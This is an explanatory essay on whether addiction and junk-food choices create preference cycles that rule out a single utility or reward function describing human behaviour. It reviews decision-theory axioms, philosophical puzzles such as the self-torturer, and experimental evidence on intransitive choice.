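# Can a utility or reward function describe human behaviour if addiction makes preferences intransitive?

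## What does it mean for a utility or reward function to describe behaviour?

A utility function assigns a number to each option so that the option a person prefers always has the higher number. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy, and decision theorists use them to work out what a rational person would choose. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which programs improve by trial and error, use a related function, the reward function, which assigns a number to each moment of experience. The program's task is to maximise the sum of those numbers, with later ones counting for less.

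Utility and reward functions both represent many separate choices with a single scale of better and worse, and such a scale does not always exist. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of numbers to the three options fits those preferences. Some people argue that choices about cigarettes, other addictive drugs and junk food form cycles like this, and conclude that no single utility or reward function describes human behaviour. To judge that argument, we need evidence about how people choose and a clear idea of what it means for a function to describe someone's choices, which is not obvious.

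### Preferences and cycles

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, picture a person's preferences as her answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y she answers that she prefers x, that she prefers y, or that she finds them equally desirable. In symbols, x ≻ y means that she prefers x to y, x ~ y means a tie, and x ≽ y means that one or the other holds, so that x is at least as good as y in her eyes. Her preference relation is the set of all the facts of the form x ≻ y. (Many textbooks reserve the name for answers that are already consistent. The wider usage is handier when consistency is the point in dispute.)

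A person's preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Real people's preferences have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, but who has not judged them equally bad either. According to the same encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers see nothing irrational in such gaps, provided that she could fill them in without contradicting the preferences she does have. The gaps also do little harm when the aim is to describe her preferences, because a utility function can still respect every preference she holds, although it imposes an order where she has none.

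Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water would prefer tea to water. The full condition also covers ties: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Acyclicity is a weaker condition that rules out only preference cycles, which are chains of preferences that return to their start, such as A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A.

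The difference between the two conditions matters because numbers can still describe some preferences that are not transitive. Suppose a person who dislikes sugar is offered a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference is not transitive, but no chain of strict preferences leads back to its start, and numbers can still describe her preferences if they come with a threshold, so that she prefers one cup to another whenever its number is higher by more than a just noticeable difference. A threshold does not help with a cycle of strict preferences, because every option in the cycle would still need a higher number than the one before.

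True cycles can arise even when a person ranks the options consistently on each criterion. For example, a woman's choices can form a cycle if she compares lunches by taste, speed and health, and picks whichever of two lunches is better on at least two of these.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | curry | sandwich | salad |
| Speed | sandwich | salad | curry |
| Health | salad | curry | sandwich |

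Curry beats the sandwich on taste and health, the sandwich beats the salad on taste and speed, and the salad beats curry on speed and health. Osborne and Rubinstein present this structure as the Condorcet paradox, which is better known from elections but here arises within one person's preferences. She ranks the meals consistently on each criterion, and the cycle comes from the way she combines the three rankings.

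### When the numbers exist

No utility function can represent a preference cycle such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Suppose a function u did. Then u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), so u(A) would be greater than itself, which is impossible.

Conversely, if the options are finite in number and the preferences among them are complete and transitive (ties included), a utility function always exists. One way to build it is to score each option by the number of options it beats or ties, itself included. For tea ≻ coffee ~ juice ≻ water, tea scores 4, coffee and juice score 3 each, and water scores 1. To see why this works in general, suppose x ≽ y. By transitivity, x beats or ties everything that y beats or ties, so its score is at least as high. If the preference is strict, x also counts itself, which y does not beat or tie, so its score is strictly higher. The method fails for the cycle because A,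 B and C each beat one option and tie with themselves, so all three score 2 even though the person strictly prefers one option in each pair.

Osborne and Rubinstein prove the result differently, by removing the least preferred options and giving them 1, then removing the worst of the remainder and giving them 2, and so on. Their method gives the four drinks the numbers 3, 2, 2 and 1. Both sets of numbers are correct, because only the order counts. (Some infinite sets need a further condition, but a cycle can arise among three options, so the finite case is the one that matters here.)

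Utility in this sense therefore records a person's preferences without explaining them, and is not pleasure, benefit, or anything else she might pursue. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* stresses that a utility marks an option's place in someone's ranking, so it is a mistake to say she chose a banana over an apple because the banana contained more utility.

### Gambles

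Numbers that only rank are of limited use once chance comes in. Knowing that someone puts tea above coffee and coffee above water does not settle whether she would take coffee for certain over a coin toss between tea and water. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that four conditions on preferences between gambles are enough to settle such questions:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent.
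- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: she prefers L to M if and only if she prefers a given chance of L to the same chance of M, whenever the rest of the gamble is the same.

Anyone who meets all four conditions ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If tea has utility 1 and water has utility 0, and she is indifferent between coffee for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of tea and a 30 per cent chance of water, then coffee has utility 0.7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, but her preferences fix the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities.

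People break independence fairly reliably. The economist Maurice Allais asked about two pairs of gambles. The first pair offers either $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second offers either an 11 per cent chance of $1 million or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. The pairs differ only in an 89 per cent portion that both options in a pair share, which pays $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second, so independence requires the same choice in both. Many people choose the certain $1 million in the first pair but the 10 per cent chance of $5 million in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites an experiment in which 17 of 29 subjects did so.

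Expected utility theory fails to describe the Allais choices, but this failure is milder than a preference cycle. Someone who chooses as Allais predicted can still rank all four gambles from best to worst, and some function will represent that ranking, though it can't be a probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. A person whose preferences form a cycle has no such ranking for a function to represent.

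### Rewards and their discounted sum

In reinforcement learning the agent moves through a series of states. At each step it takes an action a in a state s, and the reward function r gives a number r(s, a) for that step. What the agent is to maximise is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 12 one step away is worth 10.8 now and beats an immediate reward of 10. Three steps away it is worth about 8.7 and loses.

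A utility function ranks whole outcomes, and an outcome may be as large as a complete history of somebody's life. A reward function scores the pieces, and the value of the history follows by addition. Every reward function with a discount factor therefore yields a utility function over histories, but plenty of utility functions over histories do not come from any reward function of this kind. Consider a man who likes the sea and the mountains equally and wants his holidays to alternate. No fixed number for "a week at the sea" captures what he wants, unless the state also records where he went last year. (A theorem gives exact conditions under which a reward function exists, and they go beyond the four axioms for gambles.)

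Rewards also can't be transformed as freely as utilities that only rank options. Squaring a set of positive utilities preserves their order, but squaring rewards can change which sequence has the higher discounted total. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 3 and then 3 total 5.7, which is more than the 5 from rewards of 5 and then 0. If each reward is squared, the totals become 17.1 and 25, so the order reverses.

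An agent that always picks the history with the larger discounted sum of rewards cannot prefer history A to B, B to C and C to A, because the sums are ordinary numbers and cannot be ranked in a cycle. But a brain or a program may learn from a reward signal, a quantity that strengthens some behaviour and weakens other behaviour, without always making the choices that maximise the sum of that quantity.

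### Fitting, maximising and being rational

"People have utility functions" can mean at least three things, and arguments about addiction often slide between them.

On the modest reading, some function fits people's choices, meaning that they choose as if they were maximising it. Osborne and Rubinstein do not claim that anyone derives her preferences from a function, only that such a function would yield the preferences she has. On a bolder reading, the person, or her brain, really does compute values and pick the highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction for expected utility, between theorists who claim only that people can be described in this way and those who hold that they can be so described because they really have the degrees of belief and desire. If a brain computes one fixed function and always acts on the result, that function fits the choices.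 But finding a function that fits does not show that the brain computes it, because the counting recipe produces a fitting function for any consistent set of choices, whatever mechanism produced them. A genuine cycle therefore refutes both readings for a single fixed function. The brain might still compute values, since values that shift from one comparison to the next could produce the cycle.

The normative claim is that a rational person ought to have preferences that some utility function represents. Its defenders argue that "better than" seems transitive by its meaning, and that a person with cyclic preferences could pay for a series of trades that leaves her where she began. These arguments are about how people should choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* compares lapses from transitivity to slips in arithmetic, which do not show that the rules of arithmetic are wrong.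 This defends the norm, but if people regularly slip, a theory on which they never do is still a false description of them. Whether human behaviour has a utility function is a question about fitting and maximising, and an addict's cycle counts against both even if the cycle is irrational.

A utility function can also fit behaviour more or less closely. Osborne and Rubinstein report on an online questionnaire with 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages. Only 15 per cent of roughly 1,300 responses contained no violation of transitivity, but the median respondent was inconsistent in just 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages. Someone who picked at random among the three permitted answers would be inconsistent in about 44. Much of the inconsistency also came from wording. A quarter of respondents were inconsistent over three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with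 its features in a different order. Almost everyone called those two equal, so the inconsistency lay in how each compared with the third, rather than in a cycle of three strict preferences. The holidays were also imaginary, so respondents had nothing at stake. The results suggest a noisy ranking rather than a stable cycle that a person would repeat.

### Reading preferences off choices

People misreport their own preferences, so economists often prefer to observe what they do. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices rather than her words. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to rebuild consumer theory on this basis, without reference to mental states. The central condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if someone chooses x when y is also available, she never chooses y but not x from any menu that contains both. *Rationality, Preferences, and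 Utility Theory* sets out the proof that choices which obey this axiom match those of someone who maximises a complete and transitive ranking.

The version of the theorem in *Choice, Preferences and Utility* assumes that the observer knows what the person would choose from every non-empty subset of the options, which for nine holidays means 511 subsets. No one has such complete data on anyone's cigarette choices, so inferring a preference relation from real purchases always involves some extrapolation.

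Choices also depend on beliefs, which makes preferences harder to infer from them. Romeo takes poison when he could have eloped with Juliet. Read strictly, his choice implies that he preferred death, but he did not know that she was alive. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* concludes that choices are evidence of preferences only together with assumptions about what the chooser believes, though some still defend revealed preference, at least for empirical economics. This matters for the study of cycles because a change of belief between two choices can look like an inconsistency in what the person wants.

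The assumption that matters most for addiction is that the options and the chooser stay the same from one observation to the next. Options change with the circumstances. Few people always prefer coffee to beer or beer to coffee; they want coffee at breakfast and beer on a hot afternoon. An observer who records only "coffee" and "beer" will see contradictory choices from a person whose preferences are consistent. The usual remedy is to include everything that matters to the person in the description of each option, but if there is no limit on what a description can include, any cycle can be removed this way.

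The chooser can also change. Observing a cycle among three options takes at least three choices, made at different times. Suppose a man takes A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday. These choices reveal a cycle only if on Wednesday he still preferred A to B and B to C. That may be a safe assumption if the options are lunches, but it is much less safe for a smoker whose craving rises and falls within hours and whose last cigarette affects how much he wants the next.

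## How does the argument from addiction and junk food go?

The argument that addiction rules out a utility function has no single author. It circulates mostly in online discussions, where people tend to put it in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has three steps:

1. Some people's choices about cigarettes, other drugs or junk food contain a preference cycle, such as A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A.
2. No single utility function can represent a preference cycle, and neither can the discounted sums that come from a reward function.
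3. Therefore no single utility or reward function describes those people's behaviour, and they are not maximising one.

The claim about numbers is simple arithmetic, and the conclusion follows if the cycles exist. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about whether people's choices contain cycles.

A harmful habit is not enough to show that someone's preferences are intransitive. In one forum discussion of compulsive gambling, a participant called gamblers' preferences incoherent because they would rather have money than not, yet take bets that lose money on average. Another participant replied that a gambler may value excitement as well as money, and that a utility function with a term for each describes him. Similarly, a smoker who knows the risks and thinks smoking is worth them has a consistent ranking with smoking near the top.

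### The smoker's cycle

Here is a constructed example of a choice pattern that would support the argument. A woman comes home with a sealed packet of twenty cigarettes. That evening she will smoke none, one or all twenty. Her preferences are as follows.

- One ≻ none. A single cigarette would be pleasant and do her little harm, so she opens the packet.
- Twenty ≻ one. After the first cigarette, she would rather finish the packet than stop.
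- None ≻ twenty. If she has to choose between an evening without cigarettes and an evening on which she smokes the whole packet, she chooses the evening without.

These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function represents them. A reward function can't represent them either. It might give positive numbers to the puffs and negative numbers to the sore throat and the next morning's cough, but each evening's numbers still add up to a single total.

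The cycle requires a smoker to prefer one cigarette to none, twenty to one, and none to twenty. If she instead prefers one to twenty, utilities of 3 for one, 2 for none and 1 for twenty describe her preferences. If she instead prefers twenty to none, she ranks twenty first, then one, then none, and a utility function can describe that too.

Her preference for none over twenty is the hardest of the three to observe. Once she has finished the packet, she can say "I wish I hadn't", but she can no longer choose an evening without cigarettes. She could, however, reveal the preference in advance by letting her flatmate hide the packet, if she knows that she would finish it once she started.

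### The dieter's cycle

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, imagined a similar cycle in someone with dieting problems who prefers celery to starving, starving to a hot fudge sundae, and the sundae to celery. The commenter argued that a brain is, very roughly, a collection of simpler parts that vote on what to do, and that majority voting can produce such cycles.

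The comment leaves out what each part wants, but the preferences are easy to fill in. Suppose one part cares about health and ranks celery first, then nothing, then the sundae. Another cares about pleasure and ranks the sundae first, then celery, then nothing. A third cares about effort and ranks nothing first, then the sundae, then celery, which needs washing and chopping. Each of the dieter's three preferences then wins by two votes to one, as in the cycle among the three lunches.

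Someone replied that such cases generally come from a measurement problem and are not preferences the dieter would endorse on reflection. The commenter agreed that the cycle was pathological in some sense, but said there are far too many possible actions for anyone to reflect on them all.

The reply makes two points. The first is that the dieter would not endorse the cycle. This matters if the question is what he ought to eat, or what he wants deep down. It matters little if the question is whether a function describes his behaviour, because such a function has to fit the choices he regrets as well. The second point, which suggests a measurement problem, is more serious. If he ranks starving above the sundae when he is thinking about his weight, and the sundae above celery when he is standing at the freezer, an observer who combines the two answers may have created the cycle. Because the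 dieter is imaginary, we can't tell from the example whether the cycle is in his preferences or in how the observer combined them.

Others in the discussion objected that the parts of a brain may register the strength of their preferences as well as the order. The brain could then add up the strengths instead of counting votes. Suppose health scores celery 10, nothing 6 and the sundae 0; pleasure scores the sundae 10, celery 3 and nothing 0; and effort scores nothing 2, the sundae 1 and celery 0. Each part ranks the options as before, but the totals are 13 for celery, 11 for the sundae and 8 for nothing, so there is no cycle. Inner conflict therefore need not produce cycles, although the example doesn't show that the dieter's brain adds scores in this way.

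### Cycles outside addiction

The LessWrong post *Humans don't generally have utility functions* makes the general case with examples unrelated to drugs or food. In one, people value a toaster more when a more expensive one stands beside it, yet they would say that adding or removing a toaster they are not going to buy is worth almost nothing to them. The post concludes that they value the toaster more than they value the same toaster, which is a preference cycle with a single product.

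The other example uses the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to think two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. A person who makes this mistake may pay more for a bet that wins only if both things happen than for a bet that wins whenever the first thing happens, although the second bet can never do worse.

Neither example clearly shows a cycle in what people want. The bets involve a mistake about probability, and people could correct it without changing what they want. The toaster example shows a cycle only if a toaster beside a more expensive one is the same option as a toaster on its own, but a shopper may reasonably treat the more expensive one as evidence about what toasters cost.

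An earlier version of the post also cited American voters, a majority of whom preferred each of three presidential candidates to another in a circle. Commenters pointed out that this can happen even if every voter has a consistent ranking, and the author conceded the point. Another commenter suggested that people do have utility functions, but that trivial things change them quickly, and admitted that over the long run this would be hard to tell apart from having none. (A further commenter claimed that a utility function can model anything a computable agent does, which depends on what one allows the function to assign utility to.)

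The post does help the argument from addiction in one way, by noting that people with cyclic preferences need not cycle forever. They may notice what is happening and stop, or choose arbitrarily. So the fact that smokers don't endlessly swap the same three options is no evidence that their preferences are consistent.

### One more cigarette

The smoker with the packet changes her mind after the first cigarette, which makes her a doubtful witness. Philosophers have described a smoker whose preferences could all be present at once. Portmore, in *What’s a rational self-torturer to do?*, considers a woman who plans to quit. For each possible last cigarette, she would rather quit after smoking it than before, but she would also rather quit now than never. If qₙ means quitting after n more cigarettes, and N is so large that reaching it amounts to never quitting, her preferences are

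q₁ ≻ q₀, q₂ ≻ q₁, …, q_N ≻ q_(N−1), and yet q₀ ≻ q_N.

Each of the smoker's preferences is between complete plans, so the smoker could hold them all on a single morning with no change in craving. Portmore describes a dieter whose preferences about one last bite of forbidden food have the same structure. Portmore calls cyclic preferences "quite common", but gives examples rather than data.

Small risks that add up do not easily explain a smoker's preferences without a cycle, as Tenenbaum and Raffman show in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing lung cancer. Every decision about whether to smoke is then the same, so someone with stable preferences who follows standard theory either always smokes or never does.

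Suppose each cigarette gives 1 unit of pleasure and carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a cancer that takes away 50,000 units. The expected loss from each cigarette is 0.5, so a smoker should smoke it. Over 200,000 cigarettes, or about 27 years at twenty a day, the chance of cancer reaches 86 per cent and the expected loss about 43,000, but the pleasure comes to 200,000. Anyone who adds up value in this way and welcomes each cigarette must also welcome the lifetime of smoking. Many smokers don't welcome it, because they think no amount of pleasure from smoking would make up for the disease, but they still want the next cigarette. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe their preferences as nontransitive and conclude that no utility function matches such preferences.

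If the damage builds up instead, so that later cigarettes do more harm than earlier ones, a smoker with consistent preferences can have a point at which she stops. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that the standard theory might account for that case. The cycle therefore depends on whether smokers prefer the next cigarette at every point, even well past any sensible place to stop.

### The self-torturer

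In 1990, the philosopher Warren Quinn devised a case that has the same structure but doesn't involve addiction. His essay also appears in his collected papers as *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may try all the settings and compare them, after which the dial returns to where it was. He may then advance it by one setting and receive $10,000, or leave it alone. He can never turn it back down.

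He cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he prefers to advance and take the money. But the high settings are so painful that he would give up his whole fortune to return to 0. His preferences run 1 ≻ 0, 2 ≻ 1 and so on up to 1,000 ≻ 999, and then 0 ≻ 1,000.

Quinn thought most people are in a position similar to the self-torturer's. One more bite gives pleasure and does not make anyone look fatter, though very many bites do, and he suggested a similar connection "between puffs of pleasant smoking and lung cancer" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2013). But the self-torturer is not an addict. Quinn specified that he does not lack the will-power to stop. His preferences need not change either, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses him to illustrate preferences that are stable but intransitive,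 in contrast to preferences that reverse as a reward gets closer. Explaining the smoker's cycle by craving therefore does not explain the self-torturer's.

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that Quinn's description of the case contradicts itself. They call the self-torturer Alice and have her repeatedly record how she feels at each setting. She might report no discomfort 82 per cent of the time and slight discomfort 18 per cent at setting 10, and 81 and 19 per cent at setting 11. Suppose two settings feel the same only when these records are identical. If every setting felt the same as the next, setting 1,000 would feel the same as setting 0, and she would feel no pain there. But she is in pain at 1,000, so some neighbouring settings must feel different. She may still fail to notice a difference when she switches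 back and forth between two neighbouring settings, which is probably why the case seems coherent.

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that this resolves the puzzle, because Alice may care only about how she feels now and not about how often she would use a certain word for it. The puzzle also remains if every step hurts slightly more, because ten thousand dollars still seems worth a barely perceptible increase in pain, but no sum seems worth a life of agony.

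Defenders of standard theory reply that at some setting the next step must stop being worthwhile. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, compares this to the economics of pollution. A little pollution may be worth accepting for the goods that come with it, but each further unit brings less benefit, until the harm exceeds the benefit. Suppose n payments are worth 20√n to Alice and the pain at setting n reduces that value by n. Setting 100 is then worth 200 − 100 = 100, the highest value she can reach. Setting 400 is worth no more than setting 0, and setting 1,000 is worth about −368. As Quinn claims, the early steps are worth taking and the end is worse than the start. But her preferences don't form a cycle, because the step from 100 to 101, and every step after it, leaves her slightly worse off.

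Budolfson also presents a difficulty for this reply. Suppose Alice starts at what she knows is her best setting and will only ever get one offer, $10,000 to go one step further. According to the function she should refuse, yet taking the money for such a small increase in pain seems reasonable. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, whose book Budolfson is discussing, holds that cyclic preferences in such cases can be rational. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, also denies that rationality always requires transitivity. Whether or not such preferences are rational, a function with a peak misdescribes people if they would take the money at every setting and still choose 0 over 1,000.

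### How comparing by similarity produces a cycle

Voorhoeve and Binmore also explain how someone could come to have the preferences in the version with small increases in pain. They draw on work by the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who proposed that people simplify choices between options with several features. In Rubinstein's version, a person choosing between bundles of pain and money proceeds as follows:

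1. If one bundle has both less pain and more money, she takes it.
2. Otherwise she checks whether the two bundles are similar in either respect. If they are similar in pain but not in money, she ignores the pain and takes the one with more money. If they are similar in money but not in pain, she ignores the money.
3. If neither of these checks settles it, she uses some other rule.

Voorhoeve and Binmore show that this procedure can produce a cycle with only three options. Suppose an employer compares job applicants by intelligence and experience, and treats scores as similar if they differ by one point or less. If similarity does not settle the choice, the employer takes the more intelligent applicant.

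| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

The employer treats x and y as similar in intelligence, so chooses x for greater experience, and chooses y over z for the same reason. But x and z differ by two points in intelligence and four in experience. Neither difference is small enough to ignore, and the employer chooses z for greater intelligence. The employer's preferences are therefore x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x.

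Alice's choices follow the same pattern. The pain at neighbouring settings is similar but the money is not, so she ignores the pain a thousand times and considers it only when she compares the first setting with the last. The procedure would also produce the choices of Portmore's smoker. The damage from seven cigarettes seems similar to the damage from eight, so the smoker decides based on the pleasure of the eighth, but nobody treats the damage from a lifetime of smoking as similar to the damage from none.

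Voorhoeve and Binmore think the procedure can be sensible because it saves effort. Alice compares pain with pain and money with money, and never has to decide how much pain a dollar is worth. But when the procedure leads to a cycle, they think she should revise her preferences. They suggest that she compare each setting with setting 0 and ask what sum would make her indifferent between staying and moving. She might need $60,000 to give up a move to setting 11, but be willing to pay $50,000 to avoid a move to setting 749. These sums are numbers, so ranking the settings by them gives a transitive order.

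This is a plausible defence of transitivity as a norm, but it does little to support the claim that a utility function describes what people do. Voorhoeve and Binmore say that real people certainly reason by similarity, and they expect that someone who has learned that her choices form a cycle may still feel drawn to them when she sees the same pairs again. Their account therefore explains how ordinary people could choose in cycles without craving anything or changing their minds. It also suggests that the cycle depends on how the options are presented, since Alice gives one ranking when she compares neighbouring settings and another when she prices each setting against 0. Choice experiments would have to test whether smokers and dieters compare their options in this way.

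### Where the argument is open to attack

For cigarettes and junk food, the claim that people choose in cycles can fail in two places. The first is the assumption that a person makes all three choices in the same state. The woman with the packet prefers one cigarette to none before she has smoked, and twenty to one once she has nicotine in her blood. If she would have preferred one to twenty while the packet was sealed, her preferences at that moment contained no cycle.

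The second is the assumption that "none", "one" and "twenty" describe her options fully. When she chooses one cigarette over none, "none" may mean an evening of craving with a packet within reach. When she chooses none over twenty, "none" may mean an evening with the packet out of the house. If that difference matters to her, "none" refers to two different options, and her preferences do not form a cycle.

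## Do people with addictions choose in cycles when their choices are tested?

An experimenter can ask someone to make many choices in a short time between options with fixed descriptions, so the person and the options have little chance to change. Experiments like this have found some people whose choices look cyclic. But most of these experiments asked students to choose between gambles, and psychologists still disagree about whether the students' preferences were cyclic. An experiment with smokers and another with people drinking at a bar found mostly consistent choices, but neither asked anyone to choose between using a drug and abstaining.

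### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to design options that some people would reliably choose in a cycle. He was not testing whether people's preferences are transitive in general. His main experiment used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
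| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave a gamble's prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The discs for neighbouring gambles looked almost the same, so Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference in chance and take the larger prize. The discs for a and e looked clearly different, so he expected the same people to choose e over a for its better chance. The employer who ignores small differences in intelligence between job applicants follows the same rule.

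Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. He mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers, and at the end of a session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

People don't always make the same choice when they see the same pair again, so Tversky counted someone as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight students had cyclic preferences, and in five cases his statistical test ruled out chance. The first student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but e over a 85 per cent of the time. Another student said he went by the prize when the gambles were similar and by the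 chance of winning when they were very different. When Tversky asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again selected the students who seemed likely to cycle, 15 of 36, and adjusted the applicants' scores for each student. About 31 per cent of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 20 per cent he would have expected if the students had transitive preferences but chose inconsistently. When one student saw his own cycles, he said he must have made a mistake. When he heard the rule that would produce them, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

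The cycles also depended on how the options were spaced. In a new group of 36 students, 13 showed the cyclic pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky made the differences in chance larger, and 8 did when he made the differences in prize smaller. Choosing whether to smoke one more cigarette resembles choosing between neighbouring gambles, because the added harm is too small to notice but the pleasure is not. But Tversky chose his students and options to bring out cycles, so we cannot infer from his results how common cycles are.

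### How switching between rankings can look like a cycle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to the way Tversky counted choices. Someone whose preferences are transitive at every moment can still produce a cycle when an observer adds up her choices over time. Their example is an academic who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. The same could happen with a smoker who chooses between a cigarette, a snack and a walk every afternoon, if her ranking of the three depends on how she feels.

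| How she feels | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving nicotine | cigarette | snack | walk |
| Hungry | snack | walk | cigarette |
| Restless | walk | cigarette | snack |

If she feels each way on a third of her breaks, she will choose a cigarette over a snack, a snack over a walk, and a walk over a cigarette, each two-thirds of the time. Under Tversky's method, her preferences would count as a cycle, even though she has a consistent ranking on every break.

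There is a limit to the cycles that switching can produce. Any ranking of three options agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. So if P(x,y) is the proportion of the time that someone chooses x over y, and she has some ranking at every moment, then

P(x,y) + P(y,z) + P(z,x) ≤ 2.

The smoker on her breaks reaches exactly 2. If she made each of the three choices 80 per cent of the time, the sum would be 2.4, and no mixture of rankings could explain it. (Regenwetter and colleagues write the condition as P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1, which is equivalent if she must always pick one of the two options.)

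Tversky's first student exceeded the limit. He chose a over c 70 per cent of the time, c over e 60 per cent and e over a 85 per cent, which adds up to 2.15. But he saw each pair only 20 times, and someone who switches between rankings could go slightly over the limit by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the limits together and found that chance alone would produce departures as large as his about a third of the time. Six of Tversky's eight students exceeded at least one limit, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount.

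They also reanalysed data from more than 20 other studies. Most of these studies pooled many people's choices, giving 107 data sets. Twelve data sets exceeded the limits, four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce. Two studies had enough data on individuals for a proper test. One found significant violations in four of 12 birds, and the other found none in five people.

Finally, they repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students they had not selected for signs of cycling. The students chose between updated versions of his gambles, a second set of money gambles with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. One student significantly exceeded the limits in both sets of money gambles, but no one did in the set with other prizes. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences.

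Their evidence is good against the claim that cycles are common and strong, but weaker against the claim that some people have them. Pooled data can hide a few people who cycle among many who do not. A noisy cycle can also stay within the limit. If someone's preferences form a cycle but she chooses against them 40 per cent of the time, the three proportions add up to only 1.8. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a model with intransitive preferences might fit the same data, but prefer the simpler model, in which preferences are always transitive.

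Their model does not give people a single utility function, either. It needs one function for the smoker when she craves a cigarette, another when she is hungry and a third when she is restless. Under their model, her preferences are transitive at any given moment, but no single ranking of cigarette, snack and walk describes all her choices.

### Repeated choices in larger samples

In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of money lotteries, five times each. People could also put off a choice for a small fee. Dohmen and Gerasimou merged each person's five answers to the same menu, and treated two lotteries as equally good if the person had picked each at least once. On this measure, only 156 people, about half, had transitive preferences.

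The other half did not necessarily have cycles, because occasional mistakes can also make a person fail the test. Suppose a woman prefers lottery p to q and q to r. Over five rounds, she mistakenly picks q over p once and r over q once, but she always picks p over r. Her merged answers show ties between p and q and between q and r, but a strict preference for p over r. She fails the test because transitivity would require p and r to tie as well.

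None of the 308 people had a cycle of three strict preferences in their merged answers. This test can miss cyclic preferences, because a single departure from the cycle in five rounds is enough to break it. But 278 people also passed Tversky's majority test, which allows for departures. The share of people who violated transitivity at least once fell from 25 per cent in the first round to 12 per cent in the last, although no one gave them feedback. We would expect this if many of the violations came from unfamiliarity with the lotteries rather than from settled cyclic preferences.

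Birnbaum (2010) tested the rule that Tversky used to design his gambles and found that few people's choices between gambles fit any version of it. The subject is still open, though, and *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) compares explanations for why people violate transitivity.

It may not be possible to settle the dispute by counting choices. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, compare two models of someone whose choices vary. In the nontransitive model, how attractive an option seems depends on what else is on the menu, and the person chooses each option with a probability proportional to its attractiveness. In the transitive model, each option a has a value vₐ of its own, and the person chooses the probabilities pₐ that maximise

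Σ vₐpₐ − C(p),

where C(p) is a cost that depends on how she spreads her choices among the options. Fosgerau and Rehbeck prove that the two models predict the same choice frequencies if the nontransitive one meets a further condition, which implies that improving an option never makes the person choose it less often. They suggest using other evidence to tell the models apart, such as how long people take to decide or what their brains are doing.

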